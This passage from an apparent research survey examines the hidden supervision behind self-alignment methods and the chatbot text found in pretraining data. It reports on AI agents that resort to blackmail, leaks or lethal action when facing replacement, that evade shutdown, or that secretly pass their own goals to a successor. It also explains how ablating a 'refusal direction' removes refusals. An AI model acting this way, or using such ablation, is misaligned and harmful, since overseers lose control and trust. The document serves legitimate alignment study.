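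The team included no examples intended to teach safety, but Humpback tended to answer cautiously or refuse when they tried 30 sensitive prompts. Its responses were safer still with the system prompt that had accompanied the OpenAssistant examples during training. The volunteers' answers in those examples may therefore have taught the model how to handle harmful requests, though nobody had listed this guidance as an input.

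The 65-billion-parameter Humpback won 83.7% of comparisons against OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, with GPT-4 as judge. Guanaco, an assistant built on the same base model with 9,000 OpenAssistant examples, won 71.8%. A later version of Humpback, built on Llama 2, won 87.9%, below the 92.7% for LLaMA-2-Chat. Humpback depends less on earlier assistants than any other method in this section, because people wrote its answers and a fine-tuned base model did the remaining work.

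### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to score them, hoping that its scoring would improve as its answers did. They started from the base model Llama 2 70B and again used 3,200 OpenAssistant examples, choosing only top-ranked answers.

In each round, the model writes four answers to each new query and scores each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair. The team then trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique that learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

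Yuan and colleagues say that after the initial data, the model generates its own training targets and rewards. The model does generate the answers and scores, but Llama 2-Chat 70B, which was trained on Meta's human comparisons, wrote the new queries. Their results table marks Llama 2-Chat as relying on proprietary alignment data and leaves the self-rewarding models unmarked. This distinction is defensible because the column covers only training targets, which don't include queries.

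Yuan and colleagues probably borrowed the queries only for convenience, since they say they prepared them in advance to save time. In an appendix, they asked each of their own three models for new queries. Each model succeeded in all 30 cases, although the later two sometimes answered the queries as well. Yuan and colleagues did not train on queries from their own models, so it is plausible but untested that these could replace the borrowed ones.

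Human rankings mattered more, because the team used them to teach the model to judge answers. After fine-tuning the model on the 3,200 examples, the team had it write evaluations of other OpenAssistant answers. They kept an evaluation only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the volunteers had, and trained the model on 1,630 of the evaluations they kept.

| Stage | Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs (%) |
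|---|---|
| After the 3,200 examples | 65.1 |
| After adding the 1,630 judging examples | 78.7 |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 80.4 |
| After two rounds | 81.7 |

The judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding raised it by 3.0. The team also ran the loop without the judging examples. The model gave most answers a 4 or ignored the required format, so it yielded only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. It still improved on its starting point but performed far worse than the main version. This run shows that an untrained judge slows the loop down, but it produced too few pairs to show how good the judgments would have been in larger numbers.

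The wording of the scoring prompt had an even larger effect. The model fine-tuned on the 3,200 examples agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs when given the scoring prompt from the Humpback paper, and on 65.1% when given a new prompt that adds a point for each quality an answer has. The team had tried several prompts to find the most effective one. The prompt they chose is only a paragraph long, but they needed existing human preference labels to learn that it was better.

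Claude 2, a proprietary model, also helped determine when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the current model's answers to 253 validation queries with the previous checkpoint's. GPT-4 then graded the results, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before self-rewarding to 20.4% after two rounds.

### Magpie

Assistants receive each query between markers that show whose turn it is. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, found that an assistant given only the marker that opens the user's turn would invent a user's query. They then submitted that query in the normal way and recorded the answer. Repeating this produced 3 million examples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version, for $0.12 to $1.10 per thousand.

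Xu and colleagues say that Magpie requires no human intervention, no seed questions and no access to models such as GPT-4. This is true of running the pipeline, but the technique relies on Meta's earlier training of the 8-billion-parameter assistant, which they report used more than 10 million examples. They explain that the assistant generates queries because its fine-tuning data had the same format, and they suggest that it retains an implicit memory of the kinds of instructions it was trained on. If so, a Magpie query is partly a reconstruction of queries that Meta had collected or generated.

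Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 300,000 selected examples generated by the larger assistant. The new model won 25.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, while Meta's official 8-billion-parameter assistant won 22.9%. Xu and colleagues contrast their total of at most 400,000 examples with the 10 million Meta used. But Meta's assistants, trained on those 10 million, generated the smaller set. The result therefore doesn't show that 400,000 examples would have been enough without the 10 million, though it does show that a few hundred thousand can pass on much of an assistant's conversational ability.

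Other abilities transferred less well. On a set of grade-school math problems, the same fine-tuned model scored 47.9%, compared with 71.7% for Meta's assistant. Another 150,000 generated examples on math, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1%.

The best result needed one more trained model, a reward model from another project. The researchers sampled five answers to each of 100,000 queries, scored them with this model, and applied DPO to the best and worst. The win rate doubled to 50.1%. That figure therefore also depends on whatever preference data was used to train the reward model.

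Copying a strong assistant does not fully explain Magpie's results. Xu and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate 100,000 examples with Self-Instruct. A base model trained on these won 7.2% of comparisons, while one trained on 300,000 unfiltered Magpie examples from the same assistant won 22.0%. The sets differ in size, but the gap suggests that queries recovered from the assistant's own training were more useful than those generated from a small human-written pool.

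Magpie is a form of distillation because it synthesizes data by prompting aligned models, as described in the paper's full title. The phrase "from scratch" in the title means without seed questions.

### SIGMA

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Apple and Johns Hopkins University for improving a model's safety "given only a 'Model Spec'" and high-level prompts that define the goal. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave and why. The same model designs the training tasks, checks them, answers them and grades the answers.

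Zhang and colleagues used Qwen 3.6-27B, which its developer had already trained as an assistant that reasons before it answers. Their definition of the problem requires a model with this training. They adapted their spec from Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, and from a spec in an earlier research paper, then added a chapter on helpfulness. They also supplied a list of 12 domains, such as medicine and national security, and three threat models: a malicious user, a malicious environment and a misaligned model.

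From these, Qwen generated 935 scenarios and made eight attempts to turn each one into a pair of tasks that differ in one decisive fact. In one pair, an AI system manages research data. Its supervisor approves an analysis in both tasks but lets the system keep the old data afterwards in only one. Qwen also wrote the criteria for a good answer, then checked that they agreed with the spec and that at least one of the two tasks was hard enough for it to fail. This produced 7,137 pairs, or 14,274 prompts.

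For supervised fine-tuning, Qwen was shown the spec and wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The pipeline discarded answers that did not fully follow the spec and kept the one that best met the criteria. The team then trained Qwen to give such answers without seeing the spec. The table shows the results. Lower scores are better except on the last line.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning instead |
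|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (carrying out harmful requests) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (blackmail, leaks or lethal action by an agent facing replacement) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval (pursuing power or evading shutdown) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| SycophancyEval (ending on the correct answer when the user objects) | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

Most of the uncounted input lies in Qwen's earlier training, and a comparison suggests how much the method relies on it. The team had Qwen generate queries directly from the same list of domains and threats, then answer them with the spec in view. In a pilot, every sampled answer already satisfied the judge, which was also Qwen. Training on such answers cut the Agentic Misalignment score to 11.6, nine-tenths of SIGMA's improvement on this test, without the scenarios, paired tasks or criteria. Qwen could evidently already apply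 a spec it was shown, and the training mostly made it do so without one.

The content of the spec also affected the results. When the team reduced it to the titles of its principles, misalignment fell less. When they removed the chapter on helpfulness, the model became safer but completed fewer benign tasks on AgentHarm, scoring 66.8 compared with the starting model's 76.6. Such a document counts as one input, but it contains many decisions, and Anthropic had made a good number of them.

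People also chose the tasks' topics. One of them, the threat of a misaligned model, covers situations in which an AI is tempted to avoid oversight or protect its own goals. The Agentic Misalignment test puts an agent in such a situation, so its theme is not entirely new to the model. Zhang and colleagues call their tests out of distribution because training used single questions, while the tests involve many steps and tool use.

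Besides a general goal, the pipeline's instructions include a fixed list of ways models fail and detailed guidance for each role. One of the judging prompts contains long warnings against misreading the criteria, inventing rules and treating silence as a contradiction. These warnings seem to have been written by someone who had watched earlier versions make those mistakes. If so, they record human feedback on outputs, as Dromedary-2's principles against reward hacking do.

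### When the model writes the principles

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, let the model write the rules as well. They gave Qwen3 models a small set of prompts that people had labeled harmful or benign and asked each model for a guideline to separate the two. Each model revised its guideline four times based on its own errors and chose the version it scored highest. The researchers then averaged how often the model behaved safely on harmful prompts and how often it was willing to answer benign ones. On a set of attempts to trick models into harmful answers, this average rose from 72.6% to 96.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

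The quality of the starting model made a large difference. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% with its own guideline and 92.8% with the one the 8-billion-parameter model had written. The researchers also supplied a good part of a safety policy themselves when they told the model to base the distinction on intent, the real target and whether the answer could be acted on, and not on wording.

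### Where the supervision went

| Method | Human input in the headline claim | Main inputs outside it | Where most of the uncounted input enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Principles; no harmfulness labels | 135,296 human helpfulness labels; 177,792 human-written prompts | Human preferences, through the RLHF assistant and the reward model |
| Humpback (2023) | 3,200 examples | 41,821 human-written web passages; rankings behind the examples | Web text used as answers |
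| Self-Rewarding (2024) | A small set of OpenAssistant data | Rankings that filtered the judging examples; queries from Llama 2-Chat; Claude 2 for choosing checkpoints | Human preferences, through the judging examples |
| Magpie (2024) | None | More than 10 million examples behind the source model; an outside reward model | The source model's post-training |
| Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment (2025) | A small labeled set of prompts | Post-training of Qwen3; instructions on how to draw the line | The starting model's post-training |
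| SIGMA (2026) | A spec and high-level prompts | Post-training of Qwen 3.6-27B; lists of domains, threats and failures; detailed instructions | The starting model's post-training |

The three methods at the bottom of the table rely on the starting model for supervision that earlier methods got from new labels. Constitutional AI already relied on a post-trained model in 2022, but it also used a large set of human labels. The later methods use few or none, and they use the post-trained model for more steps. In Magpie it writes the queries, and in SIGMA it also writes the grading criteria. Humpback is an exception because its extra supervision came from the web. Six well-known methods are too few to establish a trend across the field.

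As methods use fewer human labels, the documents and instructions that people write for the model become longer and more exact. Writing a spec with eight sections and pages of task instructions takes far less labor than collecting 135,296 comparisons, but it requires people who know what they want and how models tend to go wrong.

### Two different claims

Defenders of these methods can rightly reply that improving an existing assistant is a legitimate goal, and that they need not account for everything that went into the assistant if they claim only to improve it. Alignment from scratch means turning a base model into an assistant without queries, answers or judgments from a model already trained as one. Self-improvement of a post-trained model means making an assistant better with little new human input.

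The evidence for SIGMA supports the claim of self-improvement well. Zhang and colleagues compare the trained model with the same Qwen model before training, so both have the inherited supervision. After all its earlier training, Qwen still misbehaved in 79.1% of the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, and something in the new procedure eliminated most of that misbehavior.

But the result is little evidence of how much human supervision an assistant needs in total. The inherited supervision is the same before and after SIGMA, but the improvement may still depend on it, because SIGMA needs a model that can already design tasks, interpret a spec and grade answers. SIGMA also leaves the model's misunderstandings in place. If Qwen misreads a passage of the spec, it will probably make the same mistake when it designs tasks, answers them and grades the answers, so no check will catch it. Zhang and colleagues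 acknowledge that their method amplifies the model's interpretation of its spec.

Humpback comes closest to alignment from scratch, but it uses 3,200 human examples and a large amount of human-written text. Self-Rewarding Language Models would also come close if its own models wrote the queries and something other than Claude 2 chose the checkpoints. Magpie does not come close, because it needs a finished assistant and its main experiments transfer that assistant's abilities to a base model.

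The survey by Yang and colleagues adds the condition that each round of self-improvement should build on the last. SIGMA ran a single round. Yuan and colleagues ran two in Self-Rewarding Language Models, and the model's agreement with human rankings rose by 1.7 points in the first and 1.3 in the second. They expect the effect to level off in practice.

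## Chatbot text in pretraining data and its traces in base models

A method that starts from a base model avoids the supervision that went into earlier assistants only if the model's pretraining text contains little that an assistant wrote. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and people soon began posting its answers on forums, blogs and company websites. Developers who collect web pages for a new base model collect those answers too. A model that learns to predict them also learns how ChatGPT explains, hedges and declines, and OpenAI had paid people to instill those habits. Self-alignment may then partly bring out behavior that another company's annotators taught, and no stated count of human data would include their work.

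### What developers disclose

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, has made the clearest admission that chatbot text was in its pretraining data. In documents released alongside a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, and quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It adds that some of the pages contain "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", through which the base model may have picked up knowledge from other models indirectly.

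DeepSeek denies having added such text on purpose during the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, when developers often switch to their best data. Outsiders cannot check the denial because the company has not published the data. Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores developers on openness, gave DeepSeek no credit for its account of how it acquires data, partly because the account leaves unclear whether DeepSeek crawled the web itself or used existing datasets.

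DeepSeek also faced a more serious suspicion, that it had trained R1 directly on outputs from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company's researchers denied to referees that R1 had copied reasoning examples from OpenAI. They acknowledged that its base model, like most others, would have absorbed any AI-generated text already on the web. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the method worked without such copying.

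Alibaba, by contrast, used earlier Qwen models to "synthesize high-quality pre-training data" for Qwen2, according to the Qwen2 technical report (2024). As with previous Qwen models, it also included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in pretraining to improve instruction following. Qwen2's base version was therefore trained on queries paired with good answers before post-training began. It still counts as a base model in the sense that it only learned to predict text. But supervised fine-tuning also consists of predicting the text of good answers, so the two stages differ here mainly in how much other text is mixed with the demonstrations.

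Deliberate use of model-written text has since become ordinary. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard component of training large language models. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining dataset from NVIDIA for which a language model rephrased web pages. A rephrased page takes its facts from the original and its wording from the model, so rephrasing probably passes on more of an assistant's style than of its knowledge.

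Assistants also help choose which human text a base model is trained on. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024) describes a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. To make an educational version, its researchers had the assistant Llama-3-70B-Instruct score about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier on the scores and discarded every page it rated below 3, which removed 92% of the dataset. Their scoring prompt used the additive scale from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Yuan and colleagues had chosen because it agreed best with human rankings. People may have written most of the remaining text, but the classifier selected it using a standard of quality learned from a post-trained model.

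Instruction data that a developer adds deliberately is easier to audit than chatbot text that gets in by accident. The developer knows how much was added and could report it. The added data may also be concentrated, since every item shows a model how to respond to a request. ChatGPT answers collected in a web crawl are scattered among billions of other pages, and nobody has a list of them. A team that downloads somebody else's base model and aligns it with a few principles inherits both kinds of data, usually without knowing the amount of either.

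### How much of the web chatbots have written

Hugging Face also looked for accidentally included chatbot text by counting words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". Their frequency should stay roughly constant if the amount of chatbot text doesn't change. It stayed roughly constant until the 2023-14 crawl, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply.

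The timing of the rise makes chatbots the obvious explanation, but counting phrases cannot show what share of pages they wrote. People also write "delve", and articles about ChatGPT quote its stock phrases. The count would also miss the many ChatGPT answers that contain none of the seven phrases, text from chatbots with a different style, and text from which someone had removed the phrases. Only one of the phrases, "as a large language model", involves an assistant describing itself, so a rise in the others shows the spread of a writing style more than of an assistant's behavior.

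Newer studies use detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag can be far from p, the true share of pages with AI text. If a detector flags a share s of pages with AI text and a share e of pages without any, it flags f = sp + e(1 − p) of all pages, which gives p = (f − e)/(s − e). For example, if s is 60% and e is 1%, a flagged share of 10% means that about 15% of pages contain AI text.

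In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate correction of this kind to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They used two detectors and estimated error rates separately for English and other languages, also accounting for page length and site type when estimating false alarms. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

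Working backwards from those rates gives about 11% in January 2025 and 2% in February 2023. The estimate for December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, is also about 2%. Some of that 2% may be text from earlier language models, but most is probably detector error that the correction did not remove. The rise of 21.7 points since then is therefore more informative than the exact level in any one year. The low estimate for February 2023 also means that base model training data ending in early 2023 included very little chatbot text by accident.

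Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI* (2026) reports much lower figures from the same archive. Pew sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls, and its *Weekly Roundup* puts the July 2026 result at one page in ten. Visokay and colleagues' estimate a month later, for pages entirely in English, is 32.8%.

Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, leaving 58% of the pages in the archive. Even if none of the excluded pages contained AI text, including them would lower the English figure only to about 19%, nearly twice Pew's. The rest of the gap probably reflects AI pages that Pew's single detector missed, since Pew reported the flagged share without correcting for errors. If the correction by Visokay and colleagues is too large, their figure is too high. The two studies agree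 on the direction of change but differ by a factor of three on the amount.

AI text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole. Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing in 35% of pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random sample.

These figures don't measure the share of chatbot text in any particular model's pretraining data, because developers combine crawls from many years, most of them from before ChatGPT, and then filter the result. A filter that selects for academic and official sources would lower the share, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Selecting for fluent, well-organized explanations might raise it.

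The detectors also measure something broader than supervision. They count a dog-walking service's home page written by ChatGPT as one page, the same as a forum thread in which someone pastes ten of ChatGPT's refusals. A base model learns almost nothing from the home page about how to treat a dangerous request, but a good deal more from the thread.

### Refusals before any assistant training

If base models pick up assistants' habits from pretraining, they might show those habits before any assistant training. Refusing harmful requests is a useful test because developers usually attribute it to post-training. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 7B, the smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models. They gave the same requests to a chat version of each, using Vicuna for LLaMA. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened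 with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harm in a request rather than simply failing to answer. The exact rates are less certain, because small changes in a prompt can considerably alter a base model's behavior. The researchers also presented each request as a turn in a conversation between a user and an assistant or model, which gave the base models a hint about who should speak next and how.

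The team then examined how the models produced refusals. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token. The researchers averaged these over 32 harmful instructions, did the same for 32 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a "refusal direction". Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations should make a refusal more likely. Removing it means replacing each list of activations a with a − (a · r)r, where r is the direction scaled to length 1, which leaves no component along r.

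In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, adding a direction computed from the chat version made the base version refuse more often, even when the request was harmless, and removing that direction nearly eliminated the base version's refusals. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already created. This is better evidence than similar refusal rates, because two models could refuse equally often for unrelated reasons.

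The results for LLaMA 7B were less clear. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralizing. Adding either version's direction to the base model still produced refusals, but those produced by the base model's own direction were often claims of not understanding the request or being unable to fulfill it. Removing the direction had little effect on the base model. In Vicuna, removing the chat version's direction suppressed refusals, but removing the base model's did not. Fine-tuning on conversations with ChatGPT appears to have given Vicuna a way of refusing that LLaMA did not have.

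This contrast fits the idea that later base models learned to refuse from chatbot text, since LLaMA's training data predate ChatGPT. But LLaMA's refusal rate counts against a simple version of the idea, because LLaMA refused about as often as the three models did on average, even though its training data contained none of ChatGPT's answers. Another team found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data also end before ChatGPT's release.

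One of the researchers later tried Pythia-12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text released in 2020. It refused 13% of the harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. Starting the prompt with Vicuna's standard two-sentence introduction, which describes a curious user talking to a helpful and polite AI assistant, raised the refusal rate to 100%. Many of these refusals were again claims of being unable to do the task, and the researcher gave no refusal rate for harmless requests, so the model may have been declining nearly everything.

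A base model can therefore learn to refuse from text that people wrote. Novels, advice columns and customer service exchanges contain many people who decline improper requests, and the label "assistant" suggests a speaker who would do the same. Developers may increase the effect without adding any chatbot text. Google reports that it filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If the filter removed passages where somebody helps with a harmful request, refusals would make up a larger share of the remaining responses to such requests. The filter would then be a form of human supervision too, since somebody had to decide what counted as unsafe.

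The instruction data that Alibaba put into Qwen 1.5's pretraining is at least as good an explanation for the base model's refusals as ChatGPT's answers on the web. Alibaba has not released that data, so nobody outside the company can tell how many refusals it contains.

### Signs of question-and-answer training

The turn markers that Magpie uses belong to a chat template, the fixed format in which an assistant receives a conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that two base models that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics did better without such a format. An ordinary base model should do better with one, because it might follow a bare question with another question. The researchers tested the two Alibaba models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

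| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Question after four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Question in Qwen's chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Question in the template used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 21.2 | 0.0 |

Worked examples, which normally help a base model, made these two perform worse. Liu and colleagues note that Alibaba used question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in pretraining, and they hypothesize that it simply joined each question to its answer. A model trained that way would tend to produce a solution directly after a question, and any added markers would make the prompt less like its training data. Textbooks and websites also print solutions after problems, and some of the test problems may have been in the training data. Either could produce a similar pattern.

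The researchers draw a lesson for reinforcement learning on reasoning, a field close to self-alignment. DeepSeek had shown that a base model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning without any demonstrations, and many teams tried to repeat this with Qwen2.5. If the training data for those base models already included a chat model's answers, the replications were not free of demonstrations. The same doubt would apply to a self-alignment experiment on Qwen2.5.

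Liu and colleagues also compared how often several base models answered a question given without a template, instead of continuing it as text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model", although its developer says that its training data include a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. Accidentally including such answers evidently need not make a model respond like an assistant by default. DeepSeek-V3-Base may still have learned something from them that a suitable prompt would bring out, and it did answer more questions when given a template.

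Another simple test is to give a base model no prompt and look at the text to which it assigns the highest probability. Llama 3 8B starts with a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its answer, which seems unlikely for a model trained only on ordinary web pages. But a basic program, rather than a chatbot, could have generated such exercises. Llama 2 starts with a programming question with topic tags, like those on public help forums. The test can also miss known cases. JetMoE, whose developers say they added instruction data late in pretraining, starts with ordinary computer code.

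Not every recent base model can handle a chat template. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced "token-level gibberish" when prompted with one, and they conclude that the chat format comes from post-training. They got usable answers only after replacing the template with a plain instruction to answer before each question.

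This is a counterexample to the claim that new base models are simply chat models labelled as base models, especially since the much older Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled its template. It is weaker evidence that Qwen3's pretraining lacked assistants' answers. A model could be trained on millions of such answers as plain text, from web pages or instruction data, without the special tokens that mark a user's turn. The Qwen2.5 models also did worse with templates, and Liu and colleagues took that as a sign of question-and-answer training.

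Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also asked open-ended questions about what the model found fascinating or wonderful. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the post-trained model's, and "philosophy" appeared in below 9% and 34%, respectively. They interpret this as post-training amplifying an existing tendency. Some of the increase may come from the prompt format, because the two versions received different prompts.

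### Which models could have learned from ChatGPT

For the methods examined so far, the dates of the pretraining data partly settle whether it contains chatbot text. Text from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 cannot include its public answers, even if the base model's behavior suggests otherwise.

| Base model | Pretraining data | ChatGPT answers possible? | Methods that used the model or its chat version |
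|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Web pages from 2017 to 2020; Wikipedia to August 2022 | No | Dromedary; first Humpback |
| Llama 2 | To September 2022 | No | Dromedary-2; later Humpback; Self-Rewarding Language Models |
| Llama 3 8B | To March 2023 | Yes, but few | Magpie |
| Qwen3 and Qwen 3.6 | After ChatGPT's release | Yes | Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment; SIGMA |

The objection that a base model had already learned from ChatGPT therefore mostly does not apply to the original Dromedary, because nearly all of LLaMA's text was too old to include ChatGPT's output. If ChatGPT influenced that project, it more likely did so through the exemplars, with their unexplained date of September 2021. The objection also fails for Dromedary-2, though less decisively. By September 2022, the web already contained some output from GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but far fewer people had used those models than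 would soon use ChatGPT.

The objection matters most for recent work, such as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, that starts from a base model and draws conclusions about what models can do without human labels. A base model from 2025 was very probably trained on many answers from AI assistants, and its developer may have added more on purpose. The objection also applies to the later methods in the table, but it adds little there because they already inherit an assistant's supervision through a post-trained model.

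Dates also help to interpret a large difference between the base models of the two Dromedary projects. In HHH Eval, a model chooses the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers, so guessing would score about 0.5. On the harmlessness questions, LLaMA-65b scored 0.71. Sun and colleagues report 0.91 for the base version of Llama 2 70B, close to the 0.95 for both ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat.

The SALMON researchers considered Llama 2's scores so high that, in one experiment, they skipped the usual fine-tuning and applied SALMON's reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Training with principles about harmlessness raised the model's score from 0.91 to 0.93. Most of its ability to recognize a harmless answer, as measured by this test, was therefore present before any self-alignment. A team starting from LLaMA-65b would have had to teach much more of this ability.

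Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so something other than ChatGPT text must explain the improvement from 0.71 to 0.91. Meta trained Llama 2 on 40% more text than LLaMA and changed the mixture of sources. Llama 2 may also have seen the test questions, which were public before its cutoff, while LLaMA's web pages were too old to contain them.

A high score on this test does not mean that a model can judge harm reliably. Dromedary-2's self-aligned model, built on the same Llama 2, scored barely above chance on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, which come from real attempts to provoke an assistant and often contain two poor answers. A high score also does not mean that a model can write a good answer, which is harder than choosing between two finished ones.

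### Chatbot text or a more capable model

Later base models are trained on more chatbot text, but they also differ from earlier ones in almost every other respect that could make them behave like assistants. Developers train them on more text, filter it more carefully, and add instruction data and exercises. The models also get better at predicting from a short prompt what kind of speaker comes next. A more capable model could predict from the word "assistant" alone that a polite refusal should follow a request for a bomb recipe, even if its training data included none of ChatGPT's answers.

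The comparison of LLaMA 7B with Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 has this problem. The researchers point out that LLaMA may have behaved differently because it was less capable, since some of its answers were confused or repetitive. Size does not explain the result, because Qwen 1.5 was the smallest of the three, with half a billion parameters, but its developer had also included instruction data in its training. The three models differ in age, size, filtering and training data, so no calculation can attribute the difference to one cause.

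The wording of a base model's answers can be better evidence of chatbot text in its training data than how often it refuses. A more capable model might decline more harmful requests, but greater capability gives it no particular reason to open with "As an AI language model". A base model that uses such a stock phrase, in the tone and structure of a commercial assistant's refusal, has most likely been trained on such refusals. The refusals of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 resembled a chat model's in this way, while LLaMA's did not. The wording cannot show whether the examples came from a web crawl or from the developer's own instruction data, or whether the model would have refused in different words without them.

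Holding the model and the amount of text constant does not fully isolate the effect of chatbot text either. Hugging Face trained 192 small models of identical size, two for each crawl, on 27 billion tokens apiece. Models trained on the last few crawls did especially well on benchmarks, and those crawls also contained the most telltale chatbot phrases. The company's researchers wondered whether chatbot text had helped. But the web had changed in other ways between crawls, and they had already found large, unexplained differences among the older ones, so they concluded only that chatbot text did not seem to do drastic harm. Identifying its effect requires varying its amount within the same collection of pages while keeping everything else the same.

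## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Few researchers have trained base models whose pretraining data differ only in text about AI or written by AI, partly because of the cost. Each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, though the models are small by current standards.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. If the AI systems described in a model's training data mostly deceive people or seek power, the model may behave that way when told that it is an AI. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text. In a final phase called midtraining, they used 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, mixed with some multiple-choice questions.

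The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. For a filtered version, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to find documents that discuss AI or negatively portray intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining documents.

Other versions kept the ordinary text and added about 1% synthetic documents. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and either does what its developers would want (the aligned action) or does not, with an explanation of why. The documents imitate news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. Six post-trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote them.

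The test consists of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor share the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own goals. The synthetic documents cover the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question.

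The researchers then gave every model the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the training text | Base model (%) | Post-trained (%) | Post-trained and told to be helpful, honest and harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
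| None | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned AI added in 1 billion extra tokens at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned AI added in 1 billion extra tokens at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

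The two models that received synthetic documents only in midtraining give the cleanest comparison. They started from the same checkpoint and read the same amount of text written by assistants, but one chose the misaligned action 6.0% of the time and the other 67.2%. The behavior described in the documents therefore mattered, not just the fact that assistants wrote them. Adding the aligned documents throughout training also lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 39.6% to 5.9% on the 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no documents.

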